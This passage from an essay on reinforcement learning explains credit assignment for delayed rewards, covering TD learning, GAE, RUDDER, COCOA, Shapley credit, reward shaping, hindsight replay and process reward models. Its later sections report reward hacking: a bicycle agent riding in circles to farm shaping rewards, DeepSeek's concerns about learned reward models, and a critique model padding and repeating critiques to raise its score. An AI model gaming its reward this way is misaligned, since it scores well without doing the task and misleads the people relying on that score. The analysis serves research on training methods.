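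Suppose a model has to learn a language from rewards alone. If it needs 50,000 words and each takes 20 bits, it has to learn a million bits. At Ord's rate for short episodes, that would take at least 10 billion tokens even with a pass rate of 50%, which a model that knows no words would not have. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reinforcement learning could quickly improve a strong model and still be a very poor way to build one from nothing.

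A weakness of this argument is that it is hard to count how many bits separate a pre-trained model from one that does a task well, and so hard to predict which tasks need only a few. If the model lacks a skill altogether, its pass rate stays near zero and the relevance of each bit makes no difference, as in the graph-search experiment.

Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning improves a model mainly at the tasks its developers chose, while pre-training on text about everything improves it in thousands of areas they never had in mind. He therefore expects fewer unplanned abilities as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, and he thinks gains on the benchmarks they target may mean less than they used to. He also says some long-standing trends in AI progress could break.

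### Progress on longer tasks

The best-known trend in task length has not slowed so far. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. When Ord wrote, METR's published estimate was that this length was doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

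These results count against the idea that longer episodes had already slowed progress on long tasks. They are weaker evidence about the information argument itself. A fixed shortage of information would make every improvement more expensive without necessarily changing the rate of progress, and companies were spending more each year. Progress would slow if episodes kept getting longer and nothing compensated, but better pre-training, partial scores and easier practice problems could all compensate.

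METR's results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in pre-training, size, tools and the amount of computation they spend on each task. Most of the tasks involve software, which is one of the areas that companies train for most heavily, so rapid progress there is compatible with Ord's prediction of depth without breadth. A direct test would take one pre-trained model, give it different amounts of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks, and compare its progress on those tasks with its progress on unrelated ones.

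## How credit is carried back from a late reward

Once an agent succeeds some of the time, it can start to assign credit. The oldest methods do this by learning a value function. A short chain of states shows how they work and why a late reward slows them down.

### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

Suppose an agent passes through ten states, always in the same order, and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the tenth. The correct value of every state is 1, but the agent's estimates all start at zero.

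The Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and then moves each estimate part of the way towards the return that followed:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α · [G_t − V(s_t)]

G_t is the return from step t onwards, and α is the learning rate, set here to 0.1. After one episode all ten estimates are 0.1, and after seven they are above one half.

One-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), doesn't wait for the end. It moves each estimate towards the reward the agent has just received plus the estimate for the next state:

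V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α · δ_t, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here δ_t is the TD error. In a chain of ten states with a reward of 1 at the end, suppose all value estimates start at zero, the step size is 0.1 and γ = 1. In the first episode, the first nine errors are zero because each state's estimate matches the next one, so only the tenth state's estimate changes, to 0.1. In the second episode, the ninth state's estimate rises to 0.01. The first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it rises by 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of the reward.

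| Episodes | First state's estimate, Monte Carlo | First state's estimate, TD(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.0000000001 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.549 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

With TD(0), the first state's estimated value passes one half in the 97th episode. In a chain of 20 states this would take about 197 episodes, so the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the reward's delay.

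Monte Carlo does better on this chain because the return never varies, but in most tasks the return does vary. Suppose a game-playing agent tries a new move and reaches a position from which it has won 700 of 1,000 earlier games, but this time it loses. Monte Carlo scores the new move as 0, while TD(0) scores it as 0.7, which is a much better estimate if the 1,000 games are a fair sample.

Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, but each one is affected by all the randomness in the rest of the episode. A TD(0) estimate is affected by only one step's randomness, but if the estimated value of the next state is wrong, the error carries over into the new estimate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias the more serious problem. An agent can average out randomness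 by collecting more data, but bias can leave it with a poor policy however much data it has.

### Eligibility traces

An agent can also compromise by adding up the next n rewards and its value estimate for the state it then reaches. With n = 5, the reward at the end of the chain reaches the last five states in the first episode.

TD(λ) averages over every value of n, giving n steps a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. To do this while the episode is still running, the agent keeps a number called an eligibility trace, z(s), for each state. At every step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state:

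V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ_t · z(s)

States the agent visited recently have large traces, so they get most of each correction. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the first state's trace has faded to 0.95⁹, or 0.63, by the time the reward arrives. The first episode therefore raises that state's estimate to 0.063, compared with 0.1 for Monte Carlo and 0 for TD(0). Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and 1 gives Monte Carlo.

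### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues used the same weights to estimate an action's advantage. Their generalized advantage estimate is

Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

A successful episode by the coin-tossing agent in the three-move maze shows what λ does. With γ = 1, as in the table, the correct values are 1/4 at the start and 1/2 at both the pillar and the last fork.

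| Action | True advantage | Correct values, λ = 0 | Correct values, λ = 1 | Values all zero, λ = 0 | Values all zero, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fork, left | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pillar, either side | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Last fork, left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

With correct values and λ = 0, a single episode gives every action the credit it deserves. If the maze involved luck, this would be true only on average. With λ = 1, the pillar gets undeserved credit, which cancels out over many episodes. But if the agent has not learned any values yet, λ = 0 gives the first turn no credit, while λ = 1 gives it some.

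Intermediate settings are therefore common, such as γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. An action 100 steps before a reward then gets a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. This small weight matters most while the value function is inaccurate. Once the values are accurate, the TD error right after the action reflects its distant effects, so the action gets credit before the reward arrives. The agent must first learn the value function, which can be slow, as the ten-state chain shows.

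### What discounting leaves out

According to Schulman and colleagues, setting λ below 1 biases the estimate only if the value function is inaccurate, while setting γ below 1 biases it even if the value function is perfect. In their experiments with simulated robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, which fits this difference.

They describe what is lost with a response function, the amount by which an action changes the expected reward l steps later:

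χ(l; s, a) = E[r_{t+l} | s, a] − E[r_{t+l} | s]

The discounted advantage is the sum of γˡ · χ(l; s, a) over all delays l. For the first turn in the maze, χ is zero for the first two rewards and 1/4 for the third. Discounting in effect drops any response delayed by much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or earn 100 points 1,000 steps from now. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 100 points are worth about 0.004 now, so a perfectly trained agent takes the 1 point. If the goal is to maximize total points, more training will not correct this choice.

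### Why recent actions get the credit

Discounting and eligibility traces rely on recency, the assumption that an action shortly before a reward is more likely to have caused it. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent picks up a key, walks for 100 steps and opens a door to a reward. With the settings above and no useful value function, the last ten actions get about 46% of the total credit, and picking up the key gets about 0.01%.

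Moving credit to the right place can fail even when the delay is known, as with the gardener's ninety days. In *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, Daley, Machado and White (2024) tested a simple version of this idea, in which each state learns from the TD error one step later instead of its own. The method failed in a task with two states and no rewards.

The two states are A and B. At each step the agent stays where it is with a probability of 40% and switches with a probability of 60%, and γ is 0.9. Both correct values are zero. If the estimates are 1 for A and −1 for B, ordinary TD learning would lower A's estimate and raise B's. The delayed rule updates A's estimate using the error at the next state, which is usually B. Since B's estimate is too low, its error averages +1.18. The upward correction that B needs mostly goes to A, and A's estimate moves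 further from zero. By the same reasoning B's estimate falls, and the two drift apart without limit.

Daley and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values if the weight on later TD errors never increases with delay. Weighting by recency therefore helps keep value learning stable, even though recency is weak evidence of cause. Several newer methods train a separate model to find the causes.

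### RUDDER and changes in the predicted return

*RUDDER* ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), presented by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues in 2019, turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. The method trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step from what has happened so far. It then rewards the agent at each step with the change in that prediction.

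In the successful maze episode, a perfect network would predict 1/4 before the first move, 1/2 after it, 1/2 after the pillar and 1 after the last turn. The changes are 1/4, 0 and 1/2, the same as the true advantages. TD learning with correct values gives the same answer, but it has to learn those values by passing information from state to state. RUDDER's network learns directly from the final return, so in principle it can connect the first move to the outcome once it has trained on enough varied episodes.

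The redistributed rewards should not change which policy is best. RUDDER ensures this by adding any difference between the actual and predicted return at the end of each episode, which keeps the episode's total reward the same. If the predictions are perfect, no action affects the expected sum of later redistributed rewards, and the agent can compare actions in a state by averaging their immediate rewards.

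The network could learn to predict the return without finding the important action. For example, if the last state shows that the agent is holding treasure, the network can ignore everything before it, and the last step gets all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore give the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of complete states. They also use an LSTM, a network with a memory, because predictions made from scratch at each step would vary slightly at random, and the agent would receive those variations as rewards.

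The method was added to PPO and tested on 52 Atari games, with each agent trained on 200 million frames. Four of the games have long delays between an action and its reward.

| Game | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, the agent received its reward only at the end of the episode, and RUDDER redistributed that reward to the moments when the agent was steering the ball and when the ball hit the pins. Across all 52 games the advantage was much smaller, with RUDDER reaching the higher final score in 29 and plain PPO in 23. The scores are averages over only three training runs. The researchers also chose the four games in the table because their rewards are delayed, so the table shows where the method helps most.

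Arjona-Medina and colleagues also claim that TD learning needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. On the ten-state chain, the first signal to reach the start is exponentially small, but the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to the chain's length. The chain is an easy case because the agent has no choices to make. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent gets a large reward at the end for defusing a bomb, but smaller immediate rewards for running away. The gap between RUDDER and a TD method on that task appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

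RUDDER must first learn to predict returns, which requires both good and bad episodes. If every episode scores zero, the correct prediction is always zero and there is nothing to redistribute. The RUDDER paper also reports that the LSTM struggles with extremely long sequences. Its Atari experiments split episodes into chunks of 500 frames, so a reward more than 500 frames after its cause would fall in a different chunk.

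### Hindsight credit and COCOA

Another approach is hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019. A model estimates how likely each earlier action was, given what happened later. If this estimate is higher than the action's probability under the policy, the action probably helped bring about the outcome.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), developed this into a method called COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis). For an action a in state s and a later reward r′, they define the contribution as

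w(s, a, r′) = p(a | s, r′) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and p(a|s,r′) is the probability that the agent took that action, given that the reward r′ came later. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how much more likely the reward is after action a than after an action drawn from the policy.

| Choice in the maze | Probability under the policy | Probability given escape | Contribution |
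|---|---|---|---|
| First fork, left | 1/2 | 1 | +1 |
| First fork, right | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Pillar, left or right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The pillar gets zero credit in every episode, so the agent doesn't have to wait for random pushes to cancel. COCOA's estimate of the policy gradient from one episode is

Σ_t [ r_t · ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ_a ∇π(a|s_t) · Σ_{k≥1} w(s_t, a, r_{t+k}) · r_{t+k} ]

The first term applies the basic update to the reward that comes immediately after an action. The second multiplies each later reward by the contribution of every action available at step t, including those the agent didn't take. The weight on a reward does not shrink just because it arrives later. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the contributions are correct.

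The original method mainly computed hindsight probabilities from later states instead of rewards, which can make every action look important. If the agent leaves footprints in the maze, the footprints show at the exit that it passed the pillar on the right, so the hindsight probability of that choice is 1 instead of 1/2. The choice then gets a contribution of +1, even though it was needed only to leave those particular footprints. When later states reveal every earlier action, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE.

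Meulemans and colleagues compared the methods in a corridor where the agent can pick up a key in its first step, then collects apples worth varying amounts, and then needs the key to open a door to a treasure. When the key and the door were 100 steps apart and exact contributions were supplied, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. It did as well as a method given the true value of every action, while the original hindsight method did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned from fewer episodes than the other methods when it estimated the contributions with a neural network.

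As the corridor got longer, the other methods' updates became noisier relative to the useful signal, but COCOA's stayed about the same. Picking up the key doesn't affect the apple rewards, so COCOA gives that action no credit for them. But a value function has to predict the total reward from apples and treasure together.

The model can confuse different rewards of the same size. When one kind of apple was worth as much as the treasure, COCOA did noticeably worse. A version that identified rewards by learned features instead of their size still did well.

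COCOA must first learn the hindsight probabilities, which change as the policy does. Suppose the agent in the maze now passes the pillar on the right 90% of the time, but the hindsight model still gives 50% for each side. The contribution of passing on the right becomes 0.5/0.9 − 1, or −0.44, and that of passing on the left becomes 0.5/0.1 − 1, or +4. Each escape then makes the agent more likely to pass on the left, although the side doesn't affect whether it escapes. The model has to learn from the current policy's episodes, so it has few examples if few of those episodes earn a reward.

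### When immediate rewards are noisy

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found that COCOA can be very noisy even with a perfect hindsight model. The noise comes from the first term of its estimate, which credits each action with the reward that immediately follows, whether or not the action affected it.

One example is a version of the umbrella problem, in which whether someone takes an umbrella in the morning determines whether they stay dry in the afternoon. Only the first of about 50 actions matters, and it earns 0.02 points at the end if correct and loses 0.02 if not. At every step before the last, the agent gets either −0.08 or +0.12 at random. The sum of these random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, 35 times the size of the final reward. COCOA gives actions from earlier steps no credit for a random reward,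 but it still uses the reward to reinforce or discourage the action just before it.

Their method, reward hindsight credit assignment (R-HCA), treats immediate rewards like later ones:

Σ_t Σ_a ∇π(a|s_t) · Σ_{k≥0} [ p_k(a|s_t, r_{t+k}) / π(a|s_t) ] · γᵏ · r_{t+k}

Here p_k is the hindsight probability for a reward k steps later. The sum now starts at k = 0, so it includes the immediate reward. If that reward is pure noise, knowing it doesn't change the probability of any action, so every ratio is 1 and the terms for the different actions cancel exactly.

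The difference is large even for a single decision. Suppose two actions earn 0.5 and −0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the agent chooses between them by coin toss. If it takes the better one and gets 5 points, REINFORCE, and therefore COCOA, makes an update of 2.5. But a result of 5 raises the probability that the agent took the better action from 50% to only 55%, so R-HCA makes an update of 0.25. In a simulation of 1,000 such choices, Ramesh and colleagues measured a variance of 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA.

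The proof that R-HCA is less noisy is short when there is only one decision. Given the state and the reward, R-HCA's update equals COCOA's update averaged over the actions the agent might have taken. Averaging removes the noise due to the choice of action, so

Var(COCOA) = Var(R-HCA) + E[ Var(COCOA | s, r) ]

The last term can't be negative, so R-HCA's variance is never higher. Ramesh and colleagues extend the result to episodes in which only the final step earns a reward. But in that case the two methods differ only at the last step, so R-HCA does little for an agent whose only difficulty is a single late reward, though it helps when noisy rewards come between an action and the late reward.

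In other tasks, R-HCA can be the noisier method. In an example from Ramesh and colleagues, every action earns 1 point immediately and the episode ends with a score of −5 or −15. The variance is 44.4 for R-HCA and 36.2 for COCOA. R-HCA has the higher variance because it removes the constant point, which happens to offset part of the negative final score, much as a baseline would.

R-HCA was then tested with a learned hindsight model. Because the policy keeps changing, the model starts from the current policy's probabilities and learns only a correction. In the umbrella problem, R-HCA learned faster than COCOA, and both learned faster than actor-critic methods, which rely on a learned critic.

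A second task varied the delay and noise separately. The agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, gaining 1 point for a catch and losing 1 for a miss, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. At every step before the last, the agent also gets a random bonus or penalty.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Paddle freezes after 4 steps, random rewards of ±1.5 | R-HCA does well, and the actor-critic method fails almost completely |
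| Paddle moves until the end, random rewards of ±1.5 | The actor-critic method becomes competitive with R-HCA |
| Random rewards of ±0.5 | The actor-critic method does best at nearly all freezing times |
| CartPole, where a pole must stay balanced | Both do nearly perfectly, and the actor-critic method learns slightly faster |
| Lunar Lander, with frequent rewards for a good approach | The actor-critic method does much better |

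R-HCA therefore has an advantage when the delay is long and the noise is high. However, its hindsight model can be hard to learn, as in Lunar Lander. The reward there depends on speed, tilt and leg contact all at once, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard to infer which action led to a given reward. If the hindsight probabilities are wrong, R-HCA credits the wrong actions.

### Replaying an episode with different actions

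COCOA's contributions average over all possible chance outcomes. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, the 2026 paper mentioned in the poker section, instead estimates what would have happened in a single episode if the agent had acted differently. Counterfactual regret minimization makes similar comparisons in games with known rules.

The method replays an episode with some actions resampled from the policy. Where the replay reaches the same state and takes the same action as the original, it reuses the recorded outcome; elsewhere, it draws a new one at random. Reusing outcomes cancels the luck that affected both versions equally.

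Several actions may all have been necessary, so the method divides the credit among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings. Each action's credit is the drop in expected return when that action is replaced, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced.

In the successful maze episode, replacing either turn with a coin toss lowers the expected return from 1 to 1/2, and replacing both lowers it to 1/4. The first replacement therefore lowers the expected return by 1/2 and the second by 1/4, so each turn's credit, averaged over the two orders of replacement, is 3/8.

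| Action | Advantage | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| First fork, left | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Pillar, either side | 0 | 0 |
| Last fork, left | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Total | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Both columns add up to the difference between the actual return of 1 and the usual return of 1/4. The advantage gives more credit to the last turn, because the agent still had an even chance of failing when it reached the last fork. The Shapley value gives the two turns equal credit, because escape required both.

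An action can also cause a reward and still be a bad decision. Suppose the poker player chooses between calling and folding by coin toss, calls with the Q♥ J♥, and wins 200 chips when the 9♥ comes. Folding would have won nothing, so replacing the call with another coin toss lowers the expected result to 100, and the bad call gets a credit of +100. When the call loses 100 chips, its credit is −50. Calling is a mistake, but this is clear only from the average credit over all 44 cards, which is −19.3. The method can remove luck that has nothing to do with an action, but the credit for taking a gamble still depends on how the gamble turns out.

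*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* proves that replacing the original rewards with these credits leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper also combines the credits with PPO and tests them in the Skill vs. Luck task, where the first of 100 actions determines whether the reward depends on the last action or on a coin toss. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the Shapley method outperformed all the others.

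Another test of the Shapley method used a combination lock of up to 25 steps. Right actions earn nothing until the end, while a wrong one ends the episode with a reward just under half the final prize. Every earlier method broke down by 15 steps. The Shapley method still worked on longer locks, but only when it also replayed the most important parts of past episodes more often, and its performance fell on the longest ones. If a replay replaces 12 of the 25 actions by coin toss, all 12 are right only once in 4,096 times, so most replays earn nothing from the final prize and give little information about any one action.

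This method needs a simulator or an accurate model of the task to run its replays, and the replays take computation. On the lock it used 16 replays per episode, which multiplied the number of steps by 17. It learned from fewer episodes than the other methods, but according to the paper it did not save simulation overall. Every run on the lock also began with one successful episode in memory, so the experiment did not test exploration.

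## Adding feedback before the final result

The methods in the last section identify which actions led to a reward the agent has already received. A designer can also add rewards before the final result. Each added reward arrives sooner and depends on fewer actions, but the agent learns to maximize these rewards too, even where they conflict with the original goal.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

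Reward shaping gives an agent feedback before the final result. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a 30-metre radius, each lap takes the bicycle up to 60 metres closer to the goal, which earns a reward, and then the same distance further away, which carries no penalty.

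Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step back still loses 1 point but a step forward earns 2. The agent then gains a point each time it goes back and forth, so it scores highest by doing this forever and never reaching the goal.

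The solution is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal's potential is also 9, and γ is 1. A step forward along the row earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3.

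| Route from the first position | Original total | With 3 points per step forward | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Back and forth ten times on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potentials add 9 points to both routes, so the direct one is still 20 points better. Each position's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over an episode of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

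F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γ in the formula makes the gain and loss cancel when later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, moving from the first position to the second earns 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 points. Moving back loses 3 points one step later, so the loss also counts as 0.9 × 3, or 2.7.

The agent can't change the potential of its starting point, but it may be able to choose how the episode ends. Designers therefore normally set the potential to zero at every ending. If the dead end in the three-move maze had a potential of 2 and the exit had 0, the agent would earn more reward by ending in the dead end than at the exit.

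With that condition, shaping lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, whatever the policy, so the actions keep the same ranking and advantages. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other change except rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, which depends on the choice of potential. If the potentials in the three-move maze were the coin-tossing agent's values, each move would immediately earn exactly its advantage, as it does when RUDDER's predictions are perfect. But a designer who knew these values would already know most of what the agent has to learn.

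In practice, the designer has to guess the potential. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step, and about 80% of its moves go the intended way. The potential is the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the guess is poor, the agent may spend a long time exploring in the wrong direction. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as starting with better or worse value estimates. Further experience can therefore correct a poor guess.

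According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Turning a failure into a success at another goal

Relabelling adds feedback without requiring a measure of progress. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit a target there.

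Hindsight experience replay gives the policy and value function the goal as an input. After each episode, it stores the episode twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal the agent did reach, such as its final state. It recalculates the rewards for the new goal.

Suppose an agent has to turn the bits 0000 into 1110 by flipping one at a time. It gets a reward of −1 after every move that doesn't reach the goal. It flips the first, fourth and second bits, then runs out of time.

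| Move | Row after the move | Reward, goal 1110 | Reward, goal 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 1101 | −1 | 0 |

All three moves look equally bad under the original goal, but the last one succeeds under the new goal, and value learning can then raise the estimated values of the earlier moves. Because the network takes both the row and the goal as input, it can also learn that flipping a mismatched bit helps, and apply this to goals it has never reached.

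Andrychowicz and colleagues found that DQN could solve this task with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with relabelling. With 50 bits there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible rows. A novelty bonus would not have helped much, because the agent could never visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target, rewarding it only for getting the object there. Relabelling made this possible, and worked better with the sparse reward than with a shaped one. For lifting, they at first had to start half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because relabelling does little for an agent that never moves the box and so only reaches the goal of leaving it where it was. They later found that the agent could learn without this if some targets were on the table.

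The method works if a program can look at a state and name a goal it satisfies, if changing the goal doesn't change how the world responds, and if the learning algorithm can use episodes in which the agent was pursuing a different goal. Tasks like moving objects and reaching places usually meet these conditions, but mathematics problems mostly don't. A wrong answer may be the right answer to another problem, but nobody knows which one. Poker is also a poor fit, because no other goal would make losing 150 chips useful to learn from.

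Relabelling can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a button sends the agent to room A or room B at random. Relabelling sets the goal to whichever room the agent reached, so the button appears to work every time, although it would take the agent to a room chosen in advance only half the time.

The share of relabelled data also matters. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios, 2025) added relabelling to AlphaZero, a method that combines learning with search. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples and became less stable with too many.

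Some goals remain too hard to hit even with relabelling. In *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent has to move a point to within 0.1 units of a target in a space 2 units wide in each dimension. Relabelling did much worse as the number of dimensions rose. If the target is away from the edges, the region within 0.1 units of it covers about 0.8% of the space in two dimensions and about one part in four trillion in ten dimensions.

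### A learned judge for each step

Language models often work on problems where there is no distance to the goal to measure and no other goal to substitute. Researchers can instead train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. Training it requires examples of good and bad steps.

One way to label the steps of a solution is to have people mark each one as right or wrong, which is slow and requires experts for hard problems. The other way requires only a way to check final answers. A language model finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the share of correct answers becomes that step's label. If six of eight continuations succeed after the first step, six after the second and one after the third, the third step probably contains a mistake.

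These labels are noisy Monte Carlo estimates of the value function. If the true success rate is 50%, a label from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points. At eight continuations per step, labelling a 20-step solution takes 160. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all eight continuations fail 92% of the time, even after a correct step, so the labels are least informative on the problems where final rewards are rarest. A wrong step can also get a good label if the model often corrects the error later.

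Once trained, the judge scores the steps of new attempts. The training method can credit each step with its own score and the scores that follow, or combine all the scores into one reward, for example by multiplying them. Ten steps with scores of 0.95 each give a reward of 0.60. If the judge wrongly gives one of them 0.2, the reward for the whole attempt falls to 0.13.

The theorems in an earlier section show what an agent can gain from seeing the true reward for each step. A judge only estimates that reward, and its errors may be systematic. Suppose a language model can solve a type of problem by method A, which is right 50% of the time, or method B, which is right 40% of the time. If we compare the methods by their final answers, it takes about 200 attempts with each for the gap to equal two standard errors. Now suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 but average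 0.05 higher for method B because its solutions are laid out more neatly. The gap in scores then equals two standard errors after only 32 attempts with each method, but it favors the worse method. More attempts make the comparison of final answers more reliable, but they also make it more likely that the judge's scores will favor method B.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* treats a learned judge's scores as a proxy for credit unless researchers have checked them against continuations or deliberate changes to a step. Of the 42 papers it audited in full, 32 propose methods that address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

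### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without one

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against using learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewards based on fixed rules for mathematics, coding and logic. One rule checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and another checks that the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required places.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for avoiding neural reward models on these tasks, whether they score steps or outcomes. The company had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy scores well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take a lot of computation and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from its report, lists two more reasons, that it is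 hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

R1-Zero, the first model in the project, was trained with only rule-based rewards and improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. A strong pre-trained model can therefore learn a great deal without step scores, though the result doesn't show how well R1-Zero would have done with them.

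DeepSeek used learned reward models for qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness. It added them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Recent results for and against

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking. The researchers trained a model to evaluate answers by writing critiques, and gave it a process reward when its critiques resembled those of human reviewers. At first they measured how many of the human points it covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. They switched to a measure that also penalizes superfluous points, but late in a long training run the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while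 its outcome reward fell.

In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success with an agent that judges itself. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward, a neutral one adds nothing, and a negative one subtracts 0.1. These rewards are not potential-based, so keeping them could change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues left them out for the first 40 training steps, while the agent's assessments were still poor. They phased them in by step 50 and phased them out between steps 70 and 80.

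One experiment compared training with feedback before the final result to training on the final reward alone, using a four-billion-parameter model. The tasks were household chores in a text game, simulated science experiments and online shopping.

| Success rate | Final reward only | With written assessments | With assessments and rewards for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
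| Science experiments | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| Online shopping | 71.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |

On average, writing the assessments added 4.5 percentage points and rewarding them added another 2.9. More than half of the improvement came from having the agent write down how it was doing, with no extra reward. The method adds up the step rewards and gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it helps rank whole attempts but doesn't identify which step mattered. At full strength, 30 positive assessments would earn 3 points, three times the usual reward for completing the task, so the schedule matters.

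### VeriGate

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a learned judge only where the final check gives no information. It builds on GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem and so has nothing to learn from when they all fail. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics set, and still did on 39.9% after one pass through the set.

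With eight attempts per problem, VeriGate works as follows:

- If some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses only the final answers.
- If all eight fail, it uses the judge's step scores.
- If all eight succeed, it ignores the judge, since the model can already solve the problem.

When the judge takes over, each step gets the total c of its own score and all later scores in the attempt. Its advantage is then

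A = (c − c̄) / σ

where c̄ is the average of these totals over every step in the group and σ is their standard deviation. If the policy finds a style that raises all the totals by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same factor, the advantages don't change and the trick earns nothing.

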